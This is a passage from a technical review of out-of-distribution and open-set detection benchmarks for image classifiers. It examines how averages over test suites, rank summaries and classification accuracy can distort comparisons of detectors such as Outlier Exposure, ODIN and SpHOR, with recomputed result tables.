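| CIFAR+50 | 98.51 | 91.81 | +6.70 |
| TinyImageNet | 60.56 | 81.31 | −20.75 |
| **Mean of four open-set tests** | 88.73 | 90.32 | −1.6 |
| **Mean of all ten** | 95.12 | 92.75 | +2.4 |

The paper prints 92.53 as the overall mean for ordinary training, but the ten values in its row average 92.75.

The detector averages 95.12% across the ten tests even though it performs close to chance on one of them. Ordinary training has a lower overall average but does better on the open-set tests, entirely because of TinyImageNet. TinyImageNet has 20 known classes, compared with four to ten in the others, so it is the most relevant test for anyone with many classes.

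The overall ranking depends on how many tests of each kind the suite contains. Ordinary training would lead if TinyImageNet had a fifth of the weight rather than a tenth, and adding two more tests with the same scores as TinyImageNet would be enough to do that. The suite instead gives more weight to photographs of scenes, which four of its ten tests use. Two of those four come from the same collection, LSUN. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) left the resized LSUN images out of its benchmarks because they contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial.

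The nine wins can still matter, though. Under the same normal assumption, the gain of 5.46 AUROC points on house numbers cuts FPR95 from about 27% to almost nothing, while the loss of 20.75 points on TinyImageNet raises it from about 65% to 90%. The loss is almost four times the gain in AUROC, but the two change the share of unknowns accepted by nearly the same amount. Which detector is better therefore depends on which unknowns it receives.

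The collapse depends on the scoring rule as well as on Outlier Exposure. With the maximum logit instead of GradNorm, Outlier Exposure training scored 80.19% on TinyImageNet, about a point below ordinary training. It scored higher than ordinary training on both parts of the suite, with 98.58% and 93.63%. An average for Outlier Exposure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scoring rule was used.

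An average can also hide where a change came from. When Wang and colleagues added Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, the energy score's overall average fell from 92.85% (recomputed from its row) to 86.32%. The whole fall came from the OOD datasets, where the mean dropped from 94.53% to 83.48%. On the open-set tests, the mean rose slightly, from 90.34% to 90.59%. These results give no reason to avoid Mixup if the only goal is to detect new classes from the same source, but someone looking only at the overall average could conclude that it does serious harm.

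Missing results cause a similar problem. One method in the same study required too much computation to run on TinyImageNet, so its open-set average covers three tests instead of four. Leaving out TinyImageNet would raise the open-set average of Outlier Exposure with GradNorm from 88.73% to 98.11%.

### The same method on a larger suite

Outlier Exposure no longer performed best when Wang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet and the fine-grained datasets of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. They scored every network by its maximum logit and took extra images from either Places, a collection of scenes, or YFCC15M, a large set of web photographs. Each dataset's figure below is the average of its easy and hard splits.

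| Training | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft | Mean as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.7 | 83.8 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 84.05 |
| Outlier Exposure, Places | 79.0 | 76.5 | 84.9 | 83.8 | 80.81 |
| Outlier Exposure, YFCC15M | 76.0 | 72.7 | 77.7 | 70.4 | 71.12 |

The printed means for Outlier Exposure don't match the paper's results on individual datasets, which average 81.03 and 74.20. Using these averages keeps the ranking the same but reduces the deficit with Places from 3.24 points to 3.02. That deficit averages a small lead on ImageNet with losses on the other three datasets, the largest being 7.3 points on birds. Three of the four datasets are fine-grained, so they largely determine the mean.

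Wang and colleagues attribute the change to overlap between the extra training images and the test images. In the small suite, the extra images were 300,000 random photographs, and the researchers found the nearest neighbours of test images from Textures and Places365 among them. This happened much less consistently on the larger suite. They also measured the distance between the extra and test data in two ways, and detection got worse as either distance grew.

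These are correlations, and the two suites differ in many other ways. A more direct test repeated the small-scale experiment with YFCC15M images in place of the 300,000 random ones. The results were no better, so size alone evidently doesn't make a set of extra images useful.

*OpenOOD v1.5* contains independent evidence for the same explanation. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, Zhang and colleagues took extra training images from 597 ImageNet classes, none of which appeared in the test. One of the near-OOD test sets, TinyImageNet, also comes from ImageNet. Outlier Exposure, which used the extra images, reached a near-OOD AUROC of 88.30%, the best of any method, compared with 80.27% for plain softmax. On the far-OOD sets it reached 81.41%, below several methods that used no extra images. The extra images seem to have helped on the near-OOD sets because they were a similar kind of picture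 to the test images, even though the classes were different.

A suite average can't separate such a benefit from a general ability to detect unknowns. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examined this problem by fitting detectors on some OOD datasets and testing them on one left out. The inflation from fitting to the test dataset fell as detectors were fitted on more of the other datasets, and it was still falling when the benchmark had no more datasets to add. But the paper argues that more datasets of the same kind won't solve the problem, because part of what a detector learns from one dataset is specific to that dataset.

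### Rankings that depend on the data

Tajwar and colleagues compared popular detectors on 16 pairs of datasets, made by combining three known datasets with seven unknown ones. They trained every network the same way and gave the detectors no OOD data for tuning. No detector beat any other on all 16 pairs.

| Comparison | Wins with all training data | Wins with a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis over ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
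| Mahalanobis over softmax | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| ODIN over softmax | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |

The Mahalanobis distance looks best of the three methods when all the training data is used, but ODIN looks best with a tenth of it. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the change to the covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate. Even when they tuned the methods' settings on OOD samples, Mahalanobis beat ODIN in 11 of 16 comparisons with full data but only 6 with little data. An average over all 16 pairs would therefore hold for only one amount of training data.

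Two toy datasets show why averaging cannot identify a detector that is better everywhere. In the first, described earlier, softmax scores 0% and distance to the nearest training point scores 100%. In the second, the unknown points lie close to the boundary between the two known classes, so softmax gives them all low confidence and scores 100%. A few stray known points near the unknowns reduce the distance method's score to 32.5%.

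Averaged over the two toy datasets, the distance detector leads the softmax detector by 66.25% to 50%. If the suite included the second dataset twice, softmax would lead by 66.7% to 55%, even though neither detector had changed. None of these averages describes how a detector behaves on either dataset.

Real benchmarks produce milder versions of this. Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods on four sets of known classes and found no single winner. Here are three scoring rules on the smallest and largest benchmarks:

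| Scoring rule | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet-1K, near / far | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 / 90.73 | 76.02 / 85.23 | 85.00 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.64 / 92.96 | 71.10 / 90.18 | 86.22 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 78.17 / 95.74 | 81.92 |

ASH has both of the best ImageNet results, even though its mean is the lowest. Nearest-neighbour distance has the highest mean but is worst on ImageNet's near-OOD images, almost five points below softmax. The mean in the final column is therefore a poor guide for an engineer choosing a rule for a large, varied set of classes.

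Adding a test dataset can change which detector has the higher average, even when the known classes and the network stay the same. On ImageNet-200, which uses 200 of ImageNet's classes, ODIN had an AUROC of 80.27% on near-OOD data and 91.71% on far-OOD data, compared with 83.34% and 90.13% for the maximum softmax probability. The benchmark has two near-OOD datasets and three far-OOD ones, so softmax has the higher average over all five, at 87.41% compared with 87.13% for ODIN. If the benchmark had one more far-OOD dataset with the same average scores as the existing three, ODIN would lead with 87.90% compared with 87.87%. For ImageNet, the "near" and "far" labels also depend partly on the detectors, because Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by how well existing methods performed on them.

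Which CLIP-based detector does best also depends on the dataset. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors that need no training images, only the names of the known classes or a few further resources. They used 17 different datasets as the known data, while most earlier work had used only ImageNet. When the known classes were bird species, the maximum logit did better than MCM, a softmax score, with an FPR95 of 2% against 23%. On ImageNet, MCM did better.

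De la Jara and colleagues explain this by what each score measures. The maximum logit depends on how well an image matches its best class name, and MCM on how far that name stands out from the others. Like other softmax scores, MCM ignores the overall level of the logits, but that level separated known birds from unknown images. MCM has a different problem with satellite pictures, which don't match any name distinctly even when they are known. Replacing CLIP with another model trained on images and text also changed the best detector in 7 of 13 groups of known data, and most of these wins were not statistical ties.

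### Other ways to combine the results

The simplest remedy is to print the difference between two methods on each dataset. A reader can then see whether a lead of two points is a steady two points or nine gains and a collapse. With dozens of datasets this becomes hard to take in, and some summary is needed. For the ten tests by Wang and colleagues, common summaries give these results:

| Summary | Outlier Exposure, GradNorm | Ordinary training, maximum logit |
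|---|---|---|
| Mean | 95.12 | 92.75 |
| Median | 99.3 | 93.5 |
| Tests won | 9 | 1 |
| Mean rank (1 is better) | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Worst test | 60.56 | 81.31 |

Ordinary training comes out ahead only when methods are compared by their worst result. The median, the number of wins and the mean rank all make the collapse less visible than the mean does, because they give a loss of 20 points no more weight than a loss of a tenth of a point. They are often recommended as more robust than the mean, which is true if the odd result is an accident, but here that result may be the most important one in the table.

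Ranks have an advantage over means when the scales differ. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) warns that a few outlier tasks can dominate a mean, and *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) objects that a mean treats different metrics as the same kind of quantity. Ranking the methods separately on each dataset avoids both problems. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) uses ranks to find groups of detectors that are statistically tied for first place. A Friedman test first checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. If they do, a second test compares the detectors pair by pair.

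The result is a shortlist of detectors, which is less misleading than naming a winner based on a lead of 0.1 points. Shortlists differed between near and far unknowns and between types of network, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report them separately. In their main analysis, they didn't correct the pairwise tests for the number of comparisons. With a correction, every shortlisted detector stayed on its list, but some excluded detectors could no longer be ruled out.

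When methods are ranked by their average rank across datasets, adding a third method can reverse the order of the first two, as can happen with candidates in elections. Suppose A beats B on three datasets and B beats A on two. A leads with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Now add method C, which comes last on the first three datasets and between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B leads. *What are the best systems?* (2022) recommends using a Kemeny consensus instead, which is the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements, in total, with the rankings on the separate datasets. In this example, it keeps A ahead of B.

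**Paired tests** can partly account for the size of each difference. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size and compares the total rank of the wins with that of the losses. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) used it to compare each pair of six detectors on 54 differences, from 27 OOD datasets and two networks. On the ten tests above, the single loss is the largest difference, so it gets rank 10, against a total of 45 for the nine wins, and the p-value is about 0.08. Counting wins alone gives 0.02. Both p-values assume that the ten tests are independent, which is doubtful because two of them use LSUN and all except TinyImageNet take their known classes from CIFAR-10.

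De la Jara and colleagues recommend reporting a detector's worst case, which suits an engineer who doesn't know what the detector will face and can't tolerate a failure. In their study, though, all seven detectors had a worst FPR95 of at least 89%. That is a good reason to test a detector on one's own data before relying on it, but it doesn't help much in choosing between them. The worst case also depends on a single dataset, which may be irrelevant to the intended use or full of known objects.

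Resampling the datasets shows how much an average depends on which ones were chosen. For the ten tests above, this means drawing ten with replacement many times and averaging the differences each time. The mean lead of 2.4 points then has a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +6, and ordinary training comes out ahead in about a fifth of the draws. The interval around a few-shot average usually leaves out this variation, along with variation from the choice of test classes. However, ten datasets is a small sample, and nobody drew them at random from the situations in which people use detectors.

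A check that takes less work is to leave out one part at a time. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network design, repeated its analysis without each of its four categories of OOD data in turn. This check can show whether a result depends on a category in the suite, but not how a missing category would affect it. In the example by Wang and colleagues, leaving out any single part does not reverse the order, although adding two could.

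The most direct remedy is to state the weights used in the average. Since the suite average for one network is the AUROC for an equal mixture of unknowns, changing the weights gives the AUROC for a different mixture. On ImageNet-200, ODIN beats softmax if more than about 66% of the expected unknowns are far-OOD, and loses otherwise. An engineer may not know the exact share but can often say whether it is above or below 66%. De la Jara and colleagues instead use weights to count DomainNet, a collection that includes several of their datasets, only once in the mean.

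Weights can be abused, as can every other choice here. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) compares four ways the same researcher could rank methods: by mean, median, mean rank or number of wins. Anyone who tries all four can report the most flattering ranking, so researchers should choose one before seeing the results.

### When an average is good enough

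Averages are still useful. Zhang and colleagues found that methods with a higher near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K tended to have a higher far-OOD AUROC as well. When results are correlated like this, an average loses little information and is less noisy than any single result. Using a fixed set of benchmarks also makes it harder to pick favourable tests. Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 recent papers and found little consistency from paper to paper.

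For a detector meant for general use, steady performance may matter more than the top score on any one test. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) makes this case for its own method, which isn't the best on every dataset but has a competitive average. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the paper averages two near-OOD and four far-OOD datasets in one column, so far-OOD data has two thirds of the weight. It also reports the result for each dataset, so readers can apply their own weights.

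A lead in the average is weakest as evidence when it is small and the separate results disagree. Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025), in *RankOOD*, trained networks to put all the classes in a consistent order of likelihood, on the idea that an unknown input would break the order. Their near-OOD results include a comparison with CRAFT, an earlier method that also uses class order:

| Known data | RankOOD | CRAFT | Difference |
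|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.21 | 91.11 | −0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.67 | 80.90 | −0.23 |
| ImageNet-200 | 85.30 | 83.65 | +1.65 |
| **Mean** | 85.39 | 85.22 | +0.17 |

RankOOD has a higher average AUROC than CRAFT but a lower AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 difference is within the variation between training runs, so a fair reading is that RankOOD loses on CIFAR-10, ties on CIFAR-100 and wins on ImageNet-200. The averages don't show which method ranks unknowns better, and the ImageNet-200 result matters most to someone with many classes. FPR95 is better evidence for RankOOD, because Denipitiyage and colleagues report a lower rate than CRAFT's on all three benchmarks, by 0.22 points on CIFAR-10, 1.14 on CIFAR-100 and 4.57 on ImageNet-200.

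## How much of a gain comes from better classification

A new training method usually changes both how well a network classifies known images and how well it detects unknown ones, and either change can raise AUROC. Vaze and colleagues trained a plain softmax classifier and two versions of ARPL, the reciprocal-point method, on the standard small benchmarks. They found that closed-set accuracy and AUROC tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.95 across the combinations of method and dataset.

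Part of that correlation comes from differences in difficulty between datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from digits of new classes, while both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet. The correlation could therefore be high even if making a classifier more accurate did not improve detection.

Results within one dataset are better evidence. For networks of many designs trained on ImageNet, the correlation between classification accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 on the hard split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark and 0.63 on the easy split. Among five ResNets, which differ mainly in depth, it was 0.99 on the hard split and 1.00 on the easy split. A vision transformer did not fit the trend, but its pretraining had included classes from the unknown splits.

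But accuracy alone doesn't determine AUROC. On TinyImageNet, the standard deviation across class splits was 4.8 points for the softmax classifier's accuracy but only 1.4 for its AUROC. Known classes that look very different from one another are easier to classify, but that doesn't necessarily make unknown classes easier to reject.

### Why the two might be linked

Vaze and colleagues offer an argument from calibration, which runs as follows:

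1. A classifier is calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level.
2. With infinite data, a classifier that minimises the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is calibrated.
3. A network with fewer test errors is probably closer to that minimum, so it should be better calibrated.
4. Low confidence is then a more reliable sign of a mistake. If it is also a sign of a new class, the more accurate network should be the better detector.

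Calibration results are only suggestive here, because calibration concerns known classes and doesn't limit the confidence a network gives to an unknown one. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence will rank known images above unknown ones. A classifier that is right 80% of the time on known classes and reports 80% confidence for every image is perfectly calibrated, but has an AUROC of 0.5 as a detector.

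Their other explanation concerns the length of the representation $h(x)$. If $w_j$ is the last layer's weight vector for class $j$ and $c$ is the correct class, the training loss for one image is

$$L = -\,w_c \cdot h(x) + \log \sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h(x)}$$

A longer vector $h(x)$ lowers the loss on images that the network classifies correctly by a clear margin. If the prediction is uncertain, a longer vector also raises the logits of wrong classes, so training tends to keep the vector short. The network will probably treat an image of a new class like one with an uncertain prediction and give it a short vector, and so a low maximum logit.

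Vaze and colleagues checked this on six known classes from CIFAR-10. All vectors started out at similar lengths, but those of known images grew much more during training. In a version with two-dimensional representations, accuracy rose from 77.4% at epoch 15 to 95.4% at epoch 200, and AUROC rose from 79.7% to 91.3%. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

### What happened when the old baseline was trained properly

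For years, papers on open-set recognition compared their methods with a softmax baseline that had an AUROC of 57.7% on TinyImageNet. Vaze and colleagues traced the figure to a 2018 paper whose public code trained every model for only 30 epochs. With 600 epochs, stronger image augmentation and label smoothing, the same kind of classifier reached 82.7%.

They then gave two published methods the same improvements. OSRCI generates artificial images to stand in for unknown classes, and ARPL+CS adds artificial "confusing" examples to ARPL. These are the mean AUROCs over the six standard tests:

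| Method | As published | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 79.0 | 92.8 |
| OSRCI | 80.8 | 86.6 |
| ARPL+CS | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| Maximum logit | – | 94.6 |

ARPL+CS initially led the softmax baseline by 14.0 points. Retraining both models cut the lead to 1.7 points, and switching the baseline's score to the maximum logit left the two 0.03 points apart. OSRCI went from leading the baseline by 1.8 points to trailing it by 6.2.

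Retraining a competing method can also understate its performance. When Vaze and colleagues trained OpenHybrid, another leading method, with their own settings, it scored well below its published results, probably because the original training used ten times as many epochs and much larger batches. They therefore used the published scores in their comparison.

A lead over an old baseline mixes the effect of the new idea with the effects of longer training, better augmentation and a different scoring rule. Papers still report the old numbers. *SpHOR* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2025), for example, lists both the old baseline's 57.7% on TinyImageNet and the retrained maximum logit's 83.0%. Its own method scores 84.1%, which is 26.4 points above the old baseline and 1.1 points above the retrained one.

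### How misclassified images lower AUROC

Ordinary AUROC counts a misclassified known image as one the detector should accept. Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023) measured how this affects the score in *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-Classified Samples*. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and TinyImageNet as the unknown, a softmax classifier had an AUROC of 75.59%. AUROC was 84.69% when they included only the known images it classified correctly, and 50.64% when they included only those it misclassified, which means softmax could barely tell the misclassified images from unknown ones.

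The overall figure is a weighted average of the other two. If $a$ is closed-set accuracy,

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

The classifier was right on 73.28% of known images. AUROC was 84.69 for those images and 50.64 for the misclassified ones, which gives an overall AUROC of 0.7328 × 84.69 + 0.2672 × 50.64 = 75.59. Each extra point of accuracy therefore adds about a third of a point to AUROC even if detection stays the same, provided that the newly corrected images score like the other correct ones.

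Better training in the same study raised accuracy from 59.41% to 73.28% and AUROC from 68.64% to 75.59%. By this formula, about 4.6 of the 7.0 AUROC points gained came from fewer classification mistakes. The other 2.4 came from better ranking, mostly of correctly classified images against unknown ones.

In unified open-set recognition, a task other researchers proposed in 2021, the detector should accept an image only if its predicted class is correct, so it should also reject misclassified images of known classes. The last column below gives AUROC under that rule. The PROSER method trains with artificial stand-ins for unknown classes.

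| Method | Accuracy | Right knowns against unknowns | Wrong knowns against unknowns | Ordinary AUROC | Unified AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 73.3 | 84.69 | 50.64 | 75.59 | 84.90 |
| OpenMax | 73.6 | 85.16 | 51.27 | 76.23 | 85.33 |
| ODIN | 72.1 | 88.35 | 64.36 | 81.65 | 86.69 |
| PROSER | 68.1 | 87.04 | 62.57 | 79.23 | 84.82 |

PROSER beats softmax by 3.6 points on ordinary AUROC despite classifying about 5% fewer of the known images correctly, but it is slightly behind on unified AUROC. ODIN's lead over softmax shrinks from 6.1 points on ordinary AUROC to 1.8 on unified AUROC. More than half of ODIN's lead on ordinary AUROC comes from ranking misclassified known images above unknown ones, which helps a user who wants to find new classes but not one who wants to avoid acting on wrong answers.

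A drawback of unified AUROC is that, unlike ordinary AUROC, it depends on the mix of known and unknown images. Misclassified images made up about a fifth of those softmax should have rejected in this test, and the share would have been larger with fewer unknown images. Different networks also misclassify different images, so the set of images to reject varies from network to network.

Cen and colleagues also compared the network's representations of the images. To their surprise, the representations of misclassified known images were more similar to those of correctly classified known images than to those of unknown images. The network may therefore contain the information needed to separate misclassified known images from images of new classes, and the scoring rule may discard it by reducing each representation to a single number.

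### Missing features rather than new ones

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that the maximum logit works mainly by detecting that familiar features are missing, not that new ones are present. A network trained on dogs and birds has learned to respond to fur, beaks and wings. A bicycle has none of these, so few features activate and every logit is low, and the network can detect the bicycle as new without having a feature for wheels.

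In a test with six known CIFAR-10 classes, an average of about 10 features responded strongly to a known image and about 6 to an unknown one. Dietterich and Guyer ran a further experiment to see whether the missing features belonged to the object or the background. They trained a classifier on eight classes of everyday objects, blurred only the object in each photograph, and recorded which features changed. They then examined 857 images from seven unknown classes.

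In the unknown image with the lowest maximum logit, about 83% of the shortfall came from features that normally activate when the object is present and that count in favour of the predicted class. Across all 857 images, these features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. A logit is a sum of feature contributions, so a low logit must have low contributions somewhere. It is more informative that features counting against the class had almost no effect, as the hypothesis predicts.

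If the hypothesis is right, it explains why higher accuracy usually improves detection, and when it won't. A better classifier tends to respond more strongly to the features of known objects, which raises their logits above those of a new object such as a bicycle. But a network that gets better at telling dogs from birds by their fur and four legs may become more confident that a fox is a dog, a mistake that Lang and colleagues call the "familiarity trap". Dietterich and Guyer conclude that detectors need more specific features, which new objects don't activate.

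Vector length can also behave differently in larger networks. In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan and colleagues say that PostMax divides the maximum logit by the length of the representation because unknown images tend to have longer vectors in large-scale models. Vaze and colleagues saw the opposite in their small network. *GHOST* (2025) also normalises the logits to reduce the effect of length, and reports that open-set performance varies dramatically between classes. But length isn't always misleading at scale, since the maximum logit, which keeps the length, was among the most reliable scores in the comparison by Wang and colleagues.

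### Label smoothing changes more than accuracy

Label smoothing moves the training targets away from 0 and 1. With smoothing strength $\varepsilon$ and $K$ known classes, one common form sets the target to $1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/K$ for the correct class and $\varepsilon/K$ for every other class. Label smoothing was part of the training recipe that improved the old baseline on TinyImageNet, and its effect there differed from that of the other changes.

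The published results are enough to show this. OSCR, the area under the open-set classification rate curve, equals $a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{right}}$, where $a$ is accuracy, so dividing OSCR by accuracy gives the AUROC for correctly classified images. Subtracting OSCR from AUROC and dividing by the error rate gives the AUROC for misclassified ones. The last two columns below are calculated this way from averages over five splits, so they are approximate. Each row adds to the one above it, and all use the maximum logit.

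| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Right knowns against unknowns | Wrong knowns against unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, simple augmentation | 64.3 | 69.6 | 79 | 53 |
| 200 epochs, better learning-rate schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 | 83 | 47 |
| Stronger augmentation | 79.8 | 76.6 | 84 | 46 |
| 600 epochs, gradual start | 82.5 | 78.4 | 85 | 46 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 | 88 | 55 |

AUROC rose by 8.8 points before label smoothing was added, and about 5.9 of those points came from fewer classification mistakes. Label smoothing added another 4.6 points, but only about 0.6 of them came from fewer mistakes. It made both correctly classified and misclassified known images easier to tell from unknown ones.

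The ablation in *SpHOR* separates the effects further. SpHOR first trains a representation in which each class has its own direction, and pushes those directions towards right angles with each other. It then freezes the representation and trains a classifier on top. Bahavan and colleagues trained SpHOR with and without label smoothing and Mixup on the bird, car and aircraft datasets of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The last two columns show how well vector length alone detects unknown images, and how similar in direction an unknown image is to the nearest known one (lower similarity is better). All figures are averages over the three datasets.

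| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, easy / hard | AUROC of length alone | Similarity to nearest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 89.6 | 86.9 / 79.4 | 75.5 | 0.74 |
| Label smoothing | 89.0 | 90.2 / 79.1 | 83.0 | 0.78 |
| Mixup | 91.7 | 91.3 / 80.9 | 64.6 | 0.67 |
| Both | 92.6 | 93.0 / 83.2 | 84.7 | 0.72 |

Label smoothing alone lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. It raised AUROC by 3.3 points on the easy splits but lowered it by 0.3 on the hard splits. It also made the length of the feature vectors more informative and their direction less informative, while Mixup did the reverse. Close relatives of known classes may activate many of the same features as those classes and so have vectors of similar length, which could explain why label smoothing alone helps only on the easy splits.

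A method can also have lower accuracy than another but higher AUROC. On aircraft images without pretraining, supervised contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent images of the same class similarly, classified 66.7% of images from known classes correctly, compared with 78.2% for an ordinary classifier. When both used the maximum logit as the score, supervised contrastive learning had the higher AUROC, by 3.9 points on the easy split and 5.5 on the hard one.

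### Separating a detection gain from an accuracy gain

The most important control is to give the baseline everything the new method uses except the new idea. Bahavan and colleagues did this for Mixup. On the hard car split, SpHOR's AUROC was 6.5 points higher than the ordinary classifier's, but only 0.8 points higher once that classifier also used Mixup.

Reporting accuracy and OSCR alongside AUROC then shows what kind of gain remains. The table compares SpHOR with the baseline that uses Mixup on two hard splits, and its last column is OSCR divided by accuracy.

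| Split | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | OSCR | Right knowns against unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Baseline with Mixup | 88.3 | 78.0 | 72.1 | 81.7 |
| | SpHOR | 90.8 | 83.3 | 79.0 | 87.0 |
| Cars | Baseline with Mixup | 91.4 | 82.4 | 78.1 | 85.4 |
| | SpHOR | 96.3 | 83.1 | 81.7 | 84.9 |

SpHOR separates known birds from unknown ones better, since only about 0.9 of its 5.3-point gain in AUROC came from fewer classification mistakes. On cars, the whole gain came from accuracy, and SpHOR was slightly worse at telling correctly classified images from unknown ones. OSCR still rose by 3.7 points on cars, which readers could easily mistake for better detection.

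These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which Vaze and colleagues avoided because ImageNet contains some of the "unknown" classes. Without pretraining, SpHOR's lead on hard birds was 13.8 points. About 8.7 of those points came from misclassifying fewer known birds, since the baseline got only 56.9% of them right.

Another option is to freeze the network and change only the scoring rule, which keeps accuracy the same. Any AUROC gain must then come from how the scores rank images, though it may still come from giving misclassified images higher scores, as Yang and colleagues found for the maximum logit on ImageNet-OOD. When a method requires retraining, researchers can compare versions with nearly equal accuracy. In the tests by Cen and colleagues, Outlier Exposure raised AUROC from 75.59% to 84.35% while accuracy rose only from 73.28% to 73.54%, so better classification explains almost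 none of that gain. The extra training images may explain it.

A gain in detection can have a simpler cause than the one a paper proposes. *SmoothOperator* adjusts label smoothing for each training image, applying more to images that already stand out clearly as members of their class. It also increases the average amount of smoothing during training, from 0.3 to 0.52 in one case. To separate the two effects, Bahavan and colleagues ran a control that gave every image in a batch the same amount of smoothing, equal to the batch's average.

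Across four training methods and three datasets, the full method raised OSCR by 0.62 points on the easy splits and 0.54 on the hard ones. The control, which changed the overall amount of smoothing without choosing it for each image, raised OSCR by 0.44 and 0.49 points. Most of the gain therefore came from changing the overall amount, and choosing it image by image added little.

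## What better semantic representations add

A detector that measures distances depends on how its network arranges images. Label smoothing and Mixup change that arrangement as a side effect of training a classifier. Researchers have also changed it deliberately, so that images with related meanings lie closer together, and some report higher AUROCs on new classes without a new scoring rule.

### Three meanings of "semantically better"

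A representation can be semantically better in at least three senses. Its distances can match human judgments of similarity. Its distances can follow a class hierarchy, so that a beagle lies closer to a poodle than to a cat, and closer to a cat than to a lorry. Or the network can learn from text as well as images, as CLIP does, so that a photograph lies near the words that describe it.

Training an ordinary image classifier doesn't directly encourage the first two. The loss rewards separating tabby cats from the other classes, but not placing them nearer to other cats than to raccoons. Training on text doesn't guarantee a human-like arrangement either. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) compared networks with people on an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three images and picks the one that belongs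 least. The network's choice was the image left over after pairing the two with the most similar representations. Guessing would match the human choice a third of the time. A large CLIP model matched it 46.7% of the time, less often than a smaller one, which matched it 52.8% of the time.

### Why the arrangement should matter for new classes

Superficial similarities can put an image from an unknown class closer to a nearest-neighbour detector's stored examples than an image from a known class. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found that a standard image classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After they trained the network to better match human judgments, it placed lizards closer to other animals and farther from unrelated things.

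Suppose lizards are the only known class, and a new photograph of a lizard lies 0.4 from the nearest stored one, a leaf 0.3 and a snake 0.6. The detector correctly ranks the snake as less familiar than the new lizard, but wrongly ranks the leaf as more familiar. In a representation closer to human judgments of similarity, the lizard might stay at 0.4 while the leaf moves to 0.8 and the snake to 0.35. The detector would then rank the leaf correctly but not the snake, so AUROC would still be 0.5.

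A more human-like arrangement should therefore make it easier to detect things that merely look like a known class, but it may make it harder to detect things that are actually related to that class. There was a hint of this in the bird experiments by Lang and colleagues, where hierarchical labels helped less with the closest species than the opposite treatment did.

### How the gLocal transform works

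The 2023 method, gLocal, leaves the network unchanged and adds one linear step after it, which replaces each representation $x$ with $Wx + b$, where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a vector. Muttenthaler and colleagues learned $W$ and $b$ from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out answers that 12,340 people gave about photographs of 1,854 objects.

Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ after the transform, computed as the dot product of their new representations. For a triplet $i, j, k$, the model gives the pair $a, b$ this probability of being the most similar:

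$$p(a,b) = \frac{e^{S_{ab}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

The alignment loss $L_{\text{global}}$ is the average of $-\log p$ for the pairs that people left together. If the three pairs in a triplet have similarities of 3, 1 and 0, the first pair has a probability of 84%. The loss for that triplet is 0.17 if people left the first pair together and 3.17 if they left the third pair together.

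Because the triplets are random, few of them contain two dogs or two chairs, and the answers mostly reflect broad categories such as animals or food. A transform that fits only these answers can throw away finer distinctions at little cost. The locality loss discourages this by comparing each image's neighbours before and after the transform:

$$L_{\text{local}} = -\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} q^{*}_{ij}\,\log q_{ij}$$

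Here $m$ is the number of ImageNet training images. A softmax turns image $i$'s cosine similarities to all the others into weights that add up to one. Image $j$'s weight is $q^{*}_{ij}$ in the original representation and $q_{ij}$ in the transformed one. At a low softmax temperature, nearly all of the weight falls on image $i$'s closest neighbours.

The full objective is

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{global}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{local}} + \lambda\,\lVert W - \bar{w}I\rVert^2$$

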